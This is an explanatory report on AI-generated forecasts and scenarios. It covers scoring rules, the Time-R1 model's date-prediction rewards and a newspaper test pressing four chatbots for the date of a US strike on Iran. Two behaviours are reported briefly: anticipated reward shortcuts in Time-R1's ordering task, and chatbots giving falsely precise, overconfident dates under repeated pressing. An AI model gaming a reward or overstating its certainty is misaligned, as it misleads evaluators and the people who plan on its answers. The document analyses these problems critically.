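# AI-generated forecasts and future scenarios: their value for planning, how they mislead, and the case for labelling them

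## Dates, probabilities and scenarios: three ways a model describes the future

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text a user gives it. When a user asks about the future, the model may answer with a date, a probability or a story. Some of these answers are forecasts, which are statements about future events that can later be checked against what happened. Ideally, a forecast includes a probability. Other answers are scenarios. A scenario describes one way the future could go, which its writer offers as possible but not as likely. The difference matters to anyone acting on the answer, but it can be hard to see because a model writes both in the same fluent prose.

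Suppose it is early January, and a company that imports car parts through a large container port asks a model what to expect when the dockworkers' contract runs out in the spring. (The port and all the numbers about it below are fictional.) The model might answer that a strike will start in March. This is a date forecast, a forecast of when an event will happen, and it can be a single date, a window ("between March and May") or a spread of probabilities over many dates. The model might instead put the chance of a strike this year at 60%. Or it might write a news article dated 14 April, in which the strike is in its fourth week, a car plant inland has stopped its assembly line because it has run out of parts, and a union official complains about the employers' last offer. The article contains no "might" or "probably" because it describes these events as if they had already happened.

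In *Time-R1*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) used one small model both to predict the month of future news events and to write headlines and short abstracts for future months. They prompted the model to write the news items from the viewpoint of the target date, "not as a prediction from the present". The items' confident tone therefore comes from the prompt and doesn't indicate how likely the events are.

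### How a model can describe events it has never read about

Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) lists April 2026 as the stated cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 as that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a question asked after a model's cutoff. On 12 December 2023, somebody asks whether SpaceX will launch a spacecraft and return it from orbit by June 2024. The model's training data end on 30 November 2023, so it cannot have read the answer (yes), which arrives on 14 March 2024.

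The model has learned from a great deal of text about similar events, including how contract talks tend to go, how long unions usually wait after a contract lapses, and what governments do when a port closes. It may also have learned something like a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If the dockworkers struck in three of their last ten contract years, the base rate is 30%, and a forecaster who knows nothing else should say 30%. The software around the model can also search for news from after the cutoff and paste it into the prompt. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) describes a simple version that provides ten news snippets per question and is meant to exclude articles published after the day of the question, though a few slipped through.

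Recent news can correct a model's forecast or mislead it. Wang, Wang and Deng asked eight models whether the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate at 2.50% on 16 July 2026. Without search tools, the models extrapolated from a long run of holds and gave another hold a probability of 0.60 to 0.83. With search, they found a split vote on the bank's committee, hints from its governor and accelerating inflation, and every model lowered that probability to 0.30 or less. The bank raised the rate. Wang and colleagues also asked whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The search returned an industry consensus well above that figure, and the models gave probabilities of 0.72 to 0.99, but the film took $43.1 million.

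### Resolution, the Brier score and calibration

Scoring a forecast requires resolution, which means deciding, by rules fixed beforehand, whether the forecast event happened. For the port, the rules would have to specify whether a one-day walkout or a lockout by the employers counts as a strike, and whose report to use. Metaculus, an online platform that scores forecasts from thousands of people, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and suggests asking instead for the country's 2050 score in a named index of freedom. Even careful rules sometimes fail. Metaculus doesn't score a question if nobody can establish what happened, which it calls "ambiguous", or if one of the question's assumptions turns out false, which it calls "annulled".

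The April news article has no resolution rule. If the strike starts in May and the car plant slows down without stopping, nobody can say whether the article was right, so its writer can never build a track record.

For yes-or-no forecasts with probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

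Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose that one model gave the strike 0.7, another gave it 0.9, and the year ends without a strike. The outcome is 0, so the first model scores $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ and the second scores $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$. Both forecasts favoured a strike, but the more confident one gets a much worse score. Had the dockworkers struck, the scores would have been 0.09 and 0.01. Counting only right and wrong calls would rank the two models equally, a weakness that *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) illustrates with forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens, and Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, use that figure as the baseline for judging a forecaster's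 skill.

Because the errors are squared, exaggeration worsens the score on average. A forecaster who correctly believes the chance is 0.7 can expect a score of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$ by reporting 0.7. Reporting 0.9 to sound more decisive raises the expected score to $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25$, which is no better than the score for reporting 0.5.

The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to report something other than what they thought. He worked through ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19, whereas saying 30% every time would have given a worse score of 0.42. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2. On the modern scale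 from 0 to 1, the two figures are half as large.) He advised forecasters without skill to state the base rate, and a forecaster earns credit by scoring better than that. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), whose subject is close to the importer's problem, applies the same test to language models by comparing their forecasts with a constant probability equal to the past rate of disruptions.

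A score of 0.49 on one question does not prove that 0.7 was a bad forecast, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Only a long run of forecasts can show calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.7 to each of 100 events, about 70 of which should occur if the model is well calibrated.

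Two models can be similarly accurate but differ in calibration. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored within a point of each other on a 100-point accuracy scale, yet the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency was 11 percentage points for Claude and about 6 for GPT. An importer who weighs the cost of extra stock against a 60% risk needs events given that probability to happen about 60% of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. A model that repeated the base rate every January would be well calibrated over the decades but would never distinguish a dangerous year from a quiet one.

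### "When?" and "whether?"

Back to the answer "March". Suppose the model's fuller view, had the importer asked for it, was that a strike this year has a 60% chance, and that if a strike happens it has a 15% chance of starting in March, more than in any other month. Then the chance of a strike starting in March is

$$0.60 \times 0.15 = 0.09$$

or 9%. March is a perfectly good answer to "when?", and it will be wrong 91 times in 100. The chance of no strike at all this year is 40%, more than four times the chance of one in March, and nothing in the word "March" hints at it.

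Statisticians who model the time until an event have a general form for this. *Odds-Structured Distributional Regression for Interpretable Time-to-Event Prediction* (2026) separates the chance that the event ever happens, written $\eta$, from the timing if it does. The chance that the event has happened by time $t$ is then

$$\eta \times P(T \le t)$$

where $T$ is the time of the event in the cases where it occurs. As $t$ grows, the second factor climbs towards 1 and the whole expression levels off at $\eta$. If we treat the year as the whole horizon, the importer's risk builds up month by month to 60% and stops there. Leave $\eta$ out and it climbs to 100%, as if every strike that could happen did.

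Some date forecasts deliberately exclude the possibility that the event won't happen. Liu and colleagues prompt their model to assume that a future event will definitely occur within the next few months or years, and they forbid the answer "No event". That is reasonable for their purpose, because they test the model on news that did happen. But the result is strictly a conditional forecast, since it gives a date on the assumption that the event will happen in that period. A reader who sees only the year and month cannot know about this assumption.

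A model that estimates probabilities better than another may be worse at predicting dates. In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) disguised the names and dates in five real events, including a tariff dispute and a company's delisting crisis. They asked six models for the probability that something would happen within a given window and for the calendar date of later developments. On scales where a trivial guesser gets about 50 out of 100, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on probabilities (73.9 to 62.5) but lower on dates (67.3 to 70.0). The benchmark includes date questions only for developments that took place, so the date score does not measure how readily a model would give a date for something that never happens.

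A better format is the Metaculus date question with an open upper end, which lets forecasters put part of their probability on "later than this". When Metaculus asked when a SpaceX Super Heavy booster would fly, the range ended on 29 March 2022. No booster had flown by then, so the question resolved as "after 29 March 2022". In this format, the importer would see a probability of 9% for March, 51% for some other month this year and 40% for "not this year".

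Metaculus also hosts questions that state their condition. In *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019), forecasters estimate when it will happen, and the page has shown an estimate of October 2036. That date is compatible with almost any view of how likely a catastrophe is, including that it is very unlikely. A headline could easily drop the "if" and turn the estimate into an alarming forecast that nobody was asked to make.

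### What detail does to a story's chances

Most scenario writers do not claim to predict the future. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked news readers, content creators and technology developers for stories of about 300 words on how generative AI might harm the news in five years' time. The researchers define a scenario as a short story with a setting, characters and a plot, and they aim for plausibility because they think prediction is impossible. They also draw on an older division of scenarios into those about what will happen, what can happen, and how to reach a chosen goal. The importer's April article reads like a prediction of what will happen, but at best it describes what can happen.

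How likely is it? Start from a strike that begins in March. For the article to come true, the strike must then outlast its first three weeks, the shipping lines must stop serving the port, importers must fail to get parts in by another route, the car plant must use up its stock, and its managers must stop the line completely instead of slowing it. Give each of those five steps a generous 80% chance, provided that the earlier ones have happened. The running total falls from 80% to 64%, 51%, 41% and finally

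$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

So if the strike starts in March, a story in which every step looks very likely still has only about one chance in three of happening. The chance of a March start is 9%, which brings the probability of the article's whole scenario down to about 3%. Details such as the union official and the complaint about the last offer lower it further.

Each added detail lowers a scenario's probability or leaves it unchanged, but it can raise the scenario's plausibility, meaning how believable it seems. The official's complaint, for example, makes the April article feel more like news. Psychologists have found in experiments that people rate some detailed stories as more likely than parts of those same stories.

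The article is still useful even if its story has only a 3% probability. The car plant could run out of parts in many other ways, such as a strike in June or a shorter strike when stocks are lower, so the chance that it stops this year is higher than the chance of this one story. Any other story told in the same detail would also be improbable. The article gives the importer a reason to ask now how many days of parts the plant holds. The 3% hardly matters for that purpose, as long as nobody reads the article as a forecast and cancels the spring orders.

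Liu and colleagues consider their model useful for planning and risk assessment but warn that it could produce misleading content about the future. To address this, they propose that users should know when a text is AI-generated, particularly when it describes an uncertain future. Such a notice is an origin label. The importer could read one on all three answers and still not know that "March" had a 9% chance and the April article about 3%. An uncertainty label would be needed to give those figures and their basis. The question is whether either kind of label helps people use such output for planning without being misled, and what the label would have to tell them.

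## Time-R1: a small model trained to date future news and to write it

Liu and colleagues built Time-R1 to work out when past events happened, predict when future ones will happen, and write news for future months. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, two of the strongest freely available models of early 2025, have 671 billion each. After training on four graphics cards, Time-R1 outscored both at dating future news and at writing it. Liu and colleagues published their scoring rules and prompts along with the results, so readers can work out what the scores mean with simple arithmetic.

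### Training in two stages

Time-R1 was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a scoring rule, the reward, determines which attempts the training strengthens. The model wrote five answers to each question, a program scored them, and the training made the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. For example, if a news item dates from November and the model answers September, October, November, January and March, the rule for dates gives these answers scores of 0.82, 0.90, 1.00, 0.82 and 0.67. The average is 0.84, so the model shifts towards October and November.

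The data came from more than 200,000 *New York Times* articles published between January 2016 and February 2025, each reduced to its headline and one- or two-sentence abstract. Stage 1 used the articles up to December 2023 for four tasks: naming the month of an article, estimating the number of months between two articles, putting three in chronological order, and filling in a blanked-out year or month. One article from May 2020 was headed "How to Build a Better Child Care System", and its abstract mentioned the coronavirus. The model reasoned that the pandemic began in early 2020 and dated the article to April 2020.

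Liu and colleagues expected the model to try shortcuts. In the ordering exercise, they cut its accuracy score by 80% if it gave all three events the same date, or if it dated them in consecutive months in the order the question listed them. By the end of Stage 1, its average score over the four exercises had risen from 0.24 to about 0.65, close to DeepSeek-R1's 0.69.

Stage 2 trained Time-R1 to date future news. The researchers wanted to test it on real articles from August 2024 to February 2025, so they trained it on real articles from January to July 2024 and invented ones for the seven test months. For each batch of invented articles, DeepSeek-V3 received three real articles from May to July 2024 and a target month, and wrote six new ones in the same style. There were about half as many invented articles as real ones. Using invented articles kept the real test articles out of training,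 but it also meant that Time-R1 practised on questions whose correct answers were the test months.

Stage 2 lasted only 100 training steps. Liu and colleagues scored the model on the test articles every ten steps and kept the version that did best, so its score on those articles somewhat overstates its ability. They then asked the same version to write future news, without training it for that task. They also released the model and the collected exercises, which they named Time-Bench.

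### The reward for naming a month

The accuracy part of the Stage 2 reward depends only on the distance between the predicted month and the month in which the article appeared:

$$R_{\text{acc}} = e^{-0.1\,\Delta m}$$

Here $\Delta m$ is the error in months, early or late. A correct date earns 1, an error of one month earns 0.90, six months earns 0.55 and a year earns 0.30. Writing the date in the required form adds 0.05, and placing the reasoning and answer between the right markers adds up to 0.05, so the maximum is 1.1. Long-winded or repetitive answers lose up to 0.5. The child care answer, scored under the same formula in Stage 1, was one month off and correctly formatted, so it earned $0.905 + 0.1 = 1.005$.

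In Stage 2, a model loses 0.2 or 0.3 points for leaving the answer blank or writing "no event", but still scores about 0.10 for a neatly formatted date that is five years wrong. The prompt also assumes that the event will occur and bans "No event" as an answer. Training therefore encourages the model to name a month and gives it no way to indicate that the event might not happen.

It can't express doubt about the month either. Suppose the dockworkers are equally likely to strike in March or in November. Answering "March" scores 1 half the time and $e^{-0.8} = 0.45$ the other half, an average of 0.72. Answering "July", halfway between, scores $e^{-0.4} = 0.67$ every time. Naming one of the two likely months therefore scores higher on average, but an importer who reads "March" doesn't learn that November is just as likely.

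Statisticians have a score for spreads of dates that avoids this. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models write as if from an earlier period, uses it to evaluate a program that estimates when a text was written. The continuous ranked probability score takes the total probability that the forecast has assigned up to each moment, written $F(t)$, and compares it with what happened:

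$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(t) - \mathbf{1}\{t \ge y\}\big)^2\,dt$$

The second term is 0 before the true date $y$ and 1 from then on, and a lower score is better. Suppose March and November are equally likely. A forecast that splits its probability evenly between them is off by one half for eight months, whichever month turns out to be right, so it scores $0.5^2 \times 8 = 2$ months. A forecast of March alone scores either 0 or 8, an average of 4, so reporting the uncertainty gives a better score on average.

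The task also differs from what a planner needs. Time-R1 receives the headline and abstract of an article written after the event. One test item has the headline "The Olympics, a Triumph of Ambition, Lift France From Its Gloom". Anyone who knows the sporting calendar can date it to August 2024, as Time-R1 did. It argued, oddly, that Olympics take two years to prepare and that the pandemic would have taken two years to resolve, but it received the full 1.1 points because the reward depends only on the date. The equivalent for the importer would be to give the model the April article about the idle car plant and ask which month it belongs to. But the importer doesn't have the article, and mostly wants to know whether there will be anything to report.

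### What a fixed answer would score

Time-R1 averaged 0.7780 on the test articles, against 0.7503 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.7036 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.6036 for the untrained base model. A version that skipped Stage 1 reached 0.7331, so the practice on past news seems to have helped.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what a model could score by ignoring the headlines. Liu and colleagues compared Time-R1 only with other language models, but that score can be calculated from their formula. The table below includes scores for giving the same answer for every article, calculated for this report on the assumption that the test articles are spread evenly over the seven months and that every answer receives the full format bonus.

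| Answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 0.604 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.704 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.750 |
| Time-R1 | 0.778 |
| "July 2024" every time | 0.784 |
| "August 2024" every time | 0.856 |
| "November 2024" every time | 0.947 |

A model that always answered "July 2024", which is before the test period, would be wrong by one to seven months. Its average score would be 0.684, or 0.784 with the format bonus. A model that always answered "November 2024" would never be wrong by more than three months.

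The real articles may not be evenly spread, but this hardly matters for the answer "November 2024". Even if every article had appeared in August or February, that answer would be three months off each time and would still earn $0.741 + 0.1 = 0.841$, well above any model in the comparison.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because the prompt doesn't specify the seven months the test covers. It places the event "within the next few months or years" without giving today's date, so a model has to guess what "next" counts from. Only somebody who knew the test period would choose November. A person asked in late July 2024 could have chosen August without knowing the period, by answering "next month" to everything, and scored 0.856. The prompt does contain a clue, since the sample answer it uses to show the required format is "2025-03", one month after the test period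 ends. A model that only copied the sample would score 0.784.

Time-R1's average score can't establish how much it learned about events rather than about the dates its test covered, because a model that ignored the headlines could have scored as high. Stage 2 gave Time-R1 practice answers running from January 2024 to February 2025, an advantage that the DeepSeek models didn't have. If those answers were evenly spread within each half of the training material, the best single answer to memorise would have been May or June 2024, which would score only 0.66 to 0.72 on the test. Time-R1 did better than that. Liu and colleagues also describe its performance as consistent across the seven months, whereas always answering "July 2024" would score about 1.0 on August articles but only 0.6 on February ones. So the model probably wasn't repeating one date, and it may well have learned to connect some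 headlines with their season or with a scheduled event.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the error in months. If Time-R1 collected the full format bonus, its accuracy score was 0.678, which corresponds to an error of 3.9 months on every prediction. (If the errors varied, their average was higher.) The figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 4.3 months, so the small model's lead is less than two weeks. An error of about four months may be tolerable for a topic that develops over years, but it spans the whole season for an importer deciding whether to bring forward the spring orders.

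### News written from the future date

For the writing task, Liu and colleagues gave the model a month and a theme, such as business or technology, and asked for three headlines with abstracts. The prompt tells the model to write realistic items from the viewpoint of the target date and to "avoid extreme or highly unlikely scenarios". Before the news items, the model must also explain "why these news items are likely to occur". The prompt therefore requests plausible stories and then an argument that they are likely, but the finished items don't show the difference between plausible and likely.

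To score the results, the researchers kept 40 varied items per month and compared them with the real *New York Times* articles of that month. A second, much smaller language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have nothing to do with each other. Each invented item $g_i$ keeps only its best match among the real items $r$, and the month's score is the average of those best matches:

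$$\text{AvgMaxSim} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40}\max_{r}\,\cos(g_i, r)$$

In one example from Liu and colleagues, Time-R1 wrote a headline for January 2025, "Global Tech Stocks Face Pressure as AI Innovations Begin to Shape the Market", and an abstract in which unnamed analysts expect companies that adopt AI well to gain and others to fall behind. The paper compares this with a real article headlined "China's A.I. Advances Spook Big Tech Investors on Wall Street", and the similarity was 0.6731. Both items concern AI and pressure on technology shares. But the real news was that Chinese competition had made investors doubt the value of the leading American companies, and the generated item mentions neither China nor that doubt. It would have told an investor little in advance, because technology shares might have a difficult month at most times.

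This was one of the better matches, since Time-R1 averaged 48.90% over the seven months. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 48.81% and the untrained base model 47.66%. The lead over DeepSeek-V3 is too small to be meaningful. DeepSeek-V3 led by about three points in both August and September, and Time-R1 led by up to three points in each of the other five months. Because the monthly differences vary so much, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.9 points, ten times the difference itself. The improvement over the base model is more believable because Time-R1 scored higher in every month, but it is only 1.2 points.

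All eight systems in the comparison score between 47.1% and 48.9%. The base model, which has 3 billion parameters and no training for the task, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1. The more likely explanation is that the measure barely distinguishes good anticipation from bad, though it is also possible that size doesn't help a model imagine the future. Scores for 40 real headlines from a year earlier would be a useful baseline, but the comparison includes only models.

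Taking the best match gives vague items an advantage. The *Times* collection averages about 1,800 articles a month, so every invented item gets a great many chances to resemble something. Return to the port, and suppose (these similarities are made up) that a headline announcing a dockworkers' strike in March would score 0.9 if the strike happened and 0.4 if it didn't. At a 9% chance, its expected score is

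$$0.09 \times 0.9 + 0.91 \times 0.4 = 0.445$$

"Importers Worry as Port Talks Drag On" might find a match of 0.55 in almost any month. Training a model for a high score would favour the second headline, although only the first gives the importer anything to check.

Invented headlines can resemble real ones without anticipating any real event. In *LLM-Generated Negative News Headlines Dataset*, Babalola, Ojokoh and Boyinbode (2025) had Meta's Llama 3 model write bad news on dozens of topics. They removed duplicates and compared the remaining 467 headlines with more than 10,000 from real newspapers, but didn't try to pair any invented headline with a real event. The invented headlines matched the real ones on measures of fluency, readability and similarity of meaning. They differed markedly only in their use of proper nouns, the names of people, places and companies that a reader would need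 in order to check whether a headline came true.

The measure also doesn't involve probability. Time-R1 doesn't assign probabilities to its news items, so a safe prediction and a lucky guess score the same if they resemble the real news equally well. Embeddings also tend to place texts on the same subject close together even when their claims conflict. A headline about the Bank of Korea holding its interest rate would probably be close to one about the bank raising it. Liu and colleagues describe the score as a measure of plausibility, which is fair. The 48.90% is not the share of the news that came true, or the chance that any item will.

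### Later tests and later forecasters

Liu and colleagues acknowledged that tests on other people's data would strengthen their findings, and *Memory-T1* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports one. It tested the public version of Time-R1 on 200 questions about the timing of events in long conversations. One might require the model to find a remark about "last night" and work out the date from the day of the conversation. Time-R1 scored 49.4% overall, the same as the base model it was built from. It did better than the base model at reasoning about events (76.9% to 66.7%) and worse at reasoning about ranges of time (44.4% to 56.3%). A 3-billion-parameter model that Du and colleagues had trained for these conversations scored 66.9%. None of the questions were about the future, so the result does not bear on Time-R1's forecasts, but it is evidence against the training having given the model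 a general grasp of time.

The claim that a small model can be trained to forecast as well as a large one has held up better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses the same training algorithm to teach models to give probabilities instead of dates. Its training targets come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as an estimate of the probability. Training a model of up to 7 billion parameters took two to three hours on a single high-end chip. Small models overtook larger ones when neither had much information about the question, but the larger models' advantage was harder to overcome when the prompt contained a lot of relevant information.

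Other researchers have left a longer gap between training and testing. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), the last training outcome dates from 29 December 2023 and the first test forecast from 1 May 2025, 16 months later. The trained model, with 30 billion parameters, still beat every leading model in the comparison. The paper also compares how often models predicted a gain with how often the shares rose, the kind of check that Time-R1's dates needed. Existing models were too optimistic, predicting a gain in 69% to 76% of cases when the shares rose in only 51%.

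Nobody seems to have found a comparable way to train models on free-form news. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains forecasting agents on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using 128 graphics processors and a news archive limited to articles from before each forecast date. Each question has a fixed list of outcomes. Extending the method to answers in the model's own words would require a rule that gives the same score to different wordings of the same forecast and still rewards honest probabilities. Cosine similarity gives different wordings roughly the same score, but it does not reward honest probabilities.

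### The remedy in the ethical statement

Liu and colleagues have planning and risk assessment in mind, and Time-R1's news items may be good enough for those uses. A risk manager who reads 40 of them might notice a danger missing from the company's list, even though most of the stories will never happen. To counter misleading uses, Liu and colleagues mainly propose labelling the origin of such texts, which they hope will lead readers to interpret them rather than simply accept them. They also call for research into safeguards.

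Labelling has a practical weakness because it depends on whoever publishes the text. Liu and colleagues released the model for anyone to run. The prompt instructs it to write a headline and an abstract that read like news from the target date, but includes no instruction to say where they came from.

Readers who see the notice still get only part of what they need. It would keep them from mistaking the item about technology shares for a real report from January 2025, but experiments with readers would have to show whether it also makes them doubt the forecast in the story. A more useful label for a date from Time-R1 would state that the model had to assume the event would happen, and that its dates for news in a seven-month test were typically off by around four months. No such figure exists for the news items, because the researchers measured how much the items resembled the news and never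 asked the model how likely they were.

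## Four chatbots asked for the date of a US strike on Iran

Time-R1 named a month because its prompt and its training discouraged any other answer. Commercial chatbots can decline to give a date, but a user who keeps asking may get one anyway. On 25 February 2026 The Jerusalem Post reported trying this with Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The newspaper asked each chatbot to consider all factors and "tell me exactly what day the US will attack Iran", then pressed for narrower answers.

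The United States was building up its forces in the region, and a senior US official had told Reuters that they would not all be in place until mid-March. On 19 February President Trump gave Iran about 10 to 15 days to make a deal, which put the deadline between 1 and 6 March. Negotiators were to meet in Geneva on 26 February. The chatbots based their answers on public reports like these.

### What the chatbots answered

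Claude at first refused to give a date, answering that any date would be invented. When pressed again, it added that even the decision-makers did not know yet. Later it offered scenarios. It rated a limited strike followed by a pause and renewed diplomatic pressure as the most likely, at 40% to 45%, and gave early to mid-March as the riskiest period. After one more prompt, it answered "7 or 8 March".

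Gemini first listed events that could decide the matter, such as Iran's written response and the end of Trump's deadline. In a "deep research" run, it gave an "exact window" from the evening of 4 March to the evening of 6 March. It also predicted that the attack would "almost certainly" begin at night, when bombers and cruise missiles would be harder for air defences to spot.

ChatGPT named 1 March, with a danger period lasting until 6 March, and changed the date to 3 March after longer research. Grok named 28 February. A later run on a test version of Grok opened with a warning that nobody could be certain, then gave the same date if the Geneva talks brought no breakthrough.

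The newspaper concluded that pressing the chatbots harder made their answers more specific, even though events had not become any clearer. That describes Claude and Gemini well, but ChatGPT and Grok named a single day early on and later only moved the date or added caveats. Several of the later answers also came from different modes of the same chatbots, so the exercise can't separate the effect of pressing from that of longer research.

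### How a guess became a prediction

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on Saturday 28 February. Within minutes, people online claimed that Grok had predicted the date. *xAI's Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran* (Çıtak, 2026) reproduced Elon Musk's comment on X: "Prediction of the future is the best measure of intelligence". *Did AI Really Predict the Date of a US–Israel Strike on Iran?* (Republic World, 2026) quoted Musk as posting that Grok had "predicted the future accurately", but those words do not appear in the post Çıtak reproduced.

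Grok got the day right but had forecast a limited US strike. OPB's *What to know about the new US-Israel attacks on Iran* (2026) describes a massive joint operation, which Trump said had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

In a follow-up article, The Jerusalem Post wrote that Grok "guessed, and the guess matched." It argued that this did not validate Grok's reasoning, since a tense news cycle leaves only a few plausible windows for a strike and one chatbot happened to pick the right day. It also thought that Grok's link to X helped the story spread, because people who share breaking news and screenshots already used X.

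The original article labelled the origin of the dates. In an editor's note, the newspaper stated that AI systems had generated all of them and that it was not predicting an attack. The label did not prevent the misreading, and it is hard to see how it could have. Everyone who shared the story already knew that the date came from a chatbot, and shared it for that reason, but did not know how likely it was that one of the four chatbots would be right by luck.

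The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also lists the exercise in its database of AI incidents. *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran* classifies it as a hazard, meaning it caused no harm but plausibly could, through misinformation or escalation. The entry's summary and the reasons for the classification are marked "AI generated". The summary implies that several models refused at first, but according to the newspaper only Claude did.

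### The chance that somebody would be right

Suppose that a strike was certain to begin between 26 February, the day of the Geneva talks, and 15 March, around the time the US forces would all be in place. Suppose also that each of those 18 days was equally likely. The final answers covered these days:

| Chatbot | Final answer | Days covered |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 28 February | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 3 March | 1 |
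| Gemini | 4 to 6 March | 3 |
| Claude | 7 or 8 March | 2 |

No two answers overlap, so together they cover seven days, and the chance that one chatbot would be right was

$$\frac{7}{18} \approx 0.39$$

or 39%, even if none of them knew anything about the timing.

A generous reader could have counted a strike on almost any of the 18 days as a hit. Including ChatGPT's earlier answer of 1 March raises the share of days covered to 8 in 18, or 44%. If Claude's "early to mid-March" also counts, taken as 1 to 15 March, the share rises to 89%, with only 26 and 27 February uncovered.

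Prices on the prediction market Polymarket from the week before the exercise show that both assumptions are rough. Jain (2026), in *Will US Strike Iran Anytime Soon Given Trump's 10-Day Window*, reported prices from about 20 February that implied a 42% chance of a strike by 7 March and 50% by 15 March. A strike was therefore far from certain, which lowers the chance of a hit. But traders also thought a strike was much more likely by 7 March than in the week after, and six of the chatbots' seven days fell in that earlier period, which raises the chance.

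A rough calculation can include both effects. According to bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026), the price on 23 February implied a 13% chance of a strike by 27 February. From there to 42% is 29 percentage points over eight days, or about 3.6 a day. The following eight days share another 8 points, or 1 a day. The chance of a strike on one of the chatbots' days was then

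$$6 \times 3.6\% + 1 \times 1\% \approx 23\%$$

This is an approximation, because the prices come from different days. Before the event, there was roughly a one in four chance that a chatbot would appear to have foreseen a war. If a strike came within the 18 days, the chance that one of the four had named the day was about half.

### Why the misses disappear

If the attack had begun on 7 March, the same story could have spread about Claude instead. People choose which forecast to share after they know the outcome, so only the correct one spreads. The newspaper had printed all four answers in advance, so its readers could at least look up the three misses.

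Most people who ask a chatbot for a date never publish the answer. Imagine that 50 of them each got a single day, picked at random from the 18. The chance that at least one of them held a correct forecast would be

$$1 - \left(\frac{17}{18}\right)^{50} \approx 0.94$$

In practice the answers would overlap more than random picks, since chatbots draw on the same news. But a reader who sees one screenshot of a correct date still can't tell whether three or three thousand other answers were wrong.

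### What can be said for Grok

Grok named a single day, in print, three days before the event, which is more than most pundits offer. If somebody had singled out Grok before the strikes, its chance of being right by luck would have been 1 in 18, or about 6%, under the simple assumptions. But people singled it out afterwards, and they would have done the same for whichever chatbot was right. That Grok gave the date twice adds little, because a model that reads the same reports again is likely to reach the same answer.

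Later reports about the timing don't give Grok's reasoning much support either. An Israeli defence official told Reuters that planners had set the launch date weeks in advance. American sources told Al-Monitor (2026) that confirmation of a meeting between Khamenei and his advisers had triggered the operation. According to The Irish Times' *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran’s supreme leader* (2026), the two governments had planned to attack at night but moved the strike to Saturday morning because of that meeting. None of this was public when Grok answered. Gemini's assumption of a night attack matched the original plan but turned out wrong.

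Some bettors may have had better grounds than Grok for naming the date. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) discusses, as a case of informed trading, six new Polymarket accounts that together made about $1.2 million. In the hours before the attack, they bet on a strike by 28 February. Anyone who had seen the plans could name the date with confidence, an advantage that a chatbot reading public news doesn't have.

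Grok would need a longer record to show skill. Suppose a chatbot answers 40 questions of this kind, each with 18 equally likely days. If it guessed, it would get about two right on average, and six or more only about 2% of the time. A chatbot that could name the correct day one time in six would average between six and seven. A few dozen forecasts could therefore reveal considerable skill, provided that somebody fixes the questions in advance and counts every answer.

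Smaller differences in forecasting skill take more questions to detect. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites a calculation published on Metaculus that compares a perfect forecaster with one whose probabilities contain random errors. Over 50 questions, the error-prone forecaster still beats the perfect one 24% of the time.

### Why pressing adds precision but no information

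If every day from 26 February to 15 March was equally likely, Claude's "early to mid-March" had an 83% chance (15 days out of 18) of including the start of the attack, and "7 or 8 March" had an 11% chance (2 days out of 18). A user who repeats the question gives the chatbot no news about Iran, so it has no new reason to favour some days over others, as an analyst might after reading an intercepted message. The narrower answer is therefore less likely to be right, although it looks like the product of more work.

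Chatbots tend to give ranges that are too narrow even when users don't press them. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models to estimate quantities and give ranges that should contain the true value 99% of the time. On average, the ranges contained it 65% of the time.

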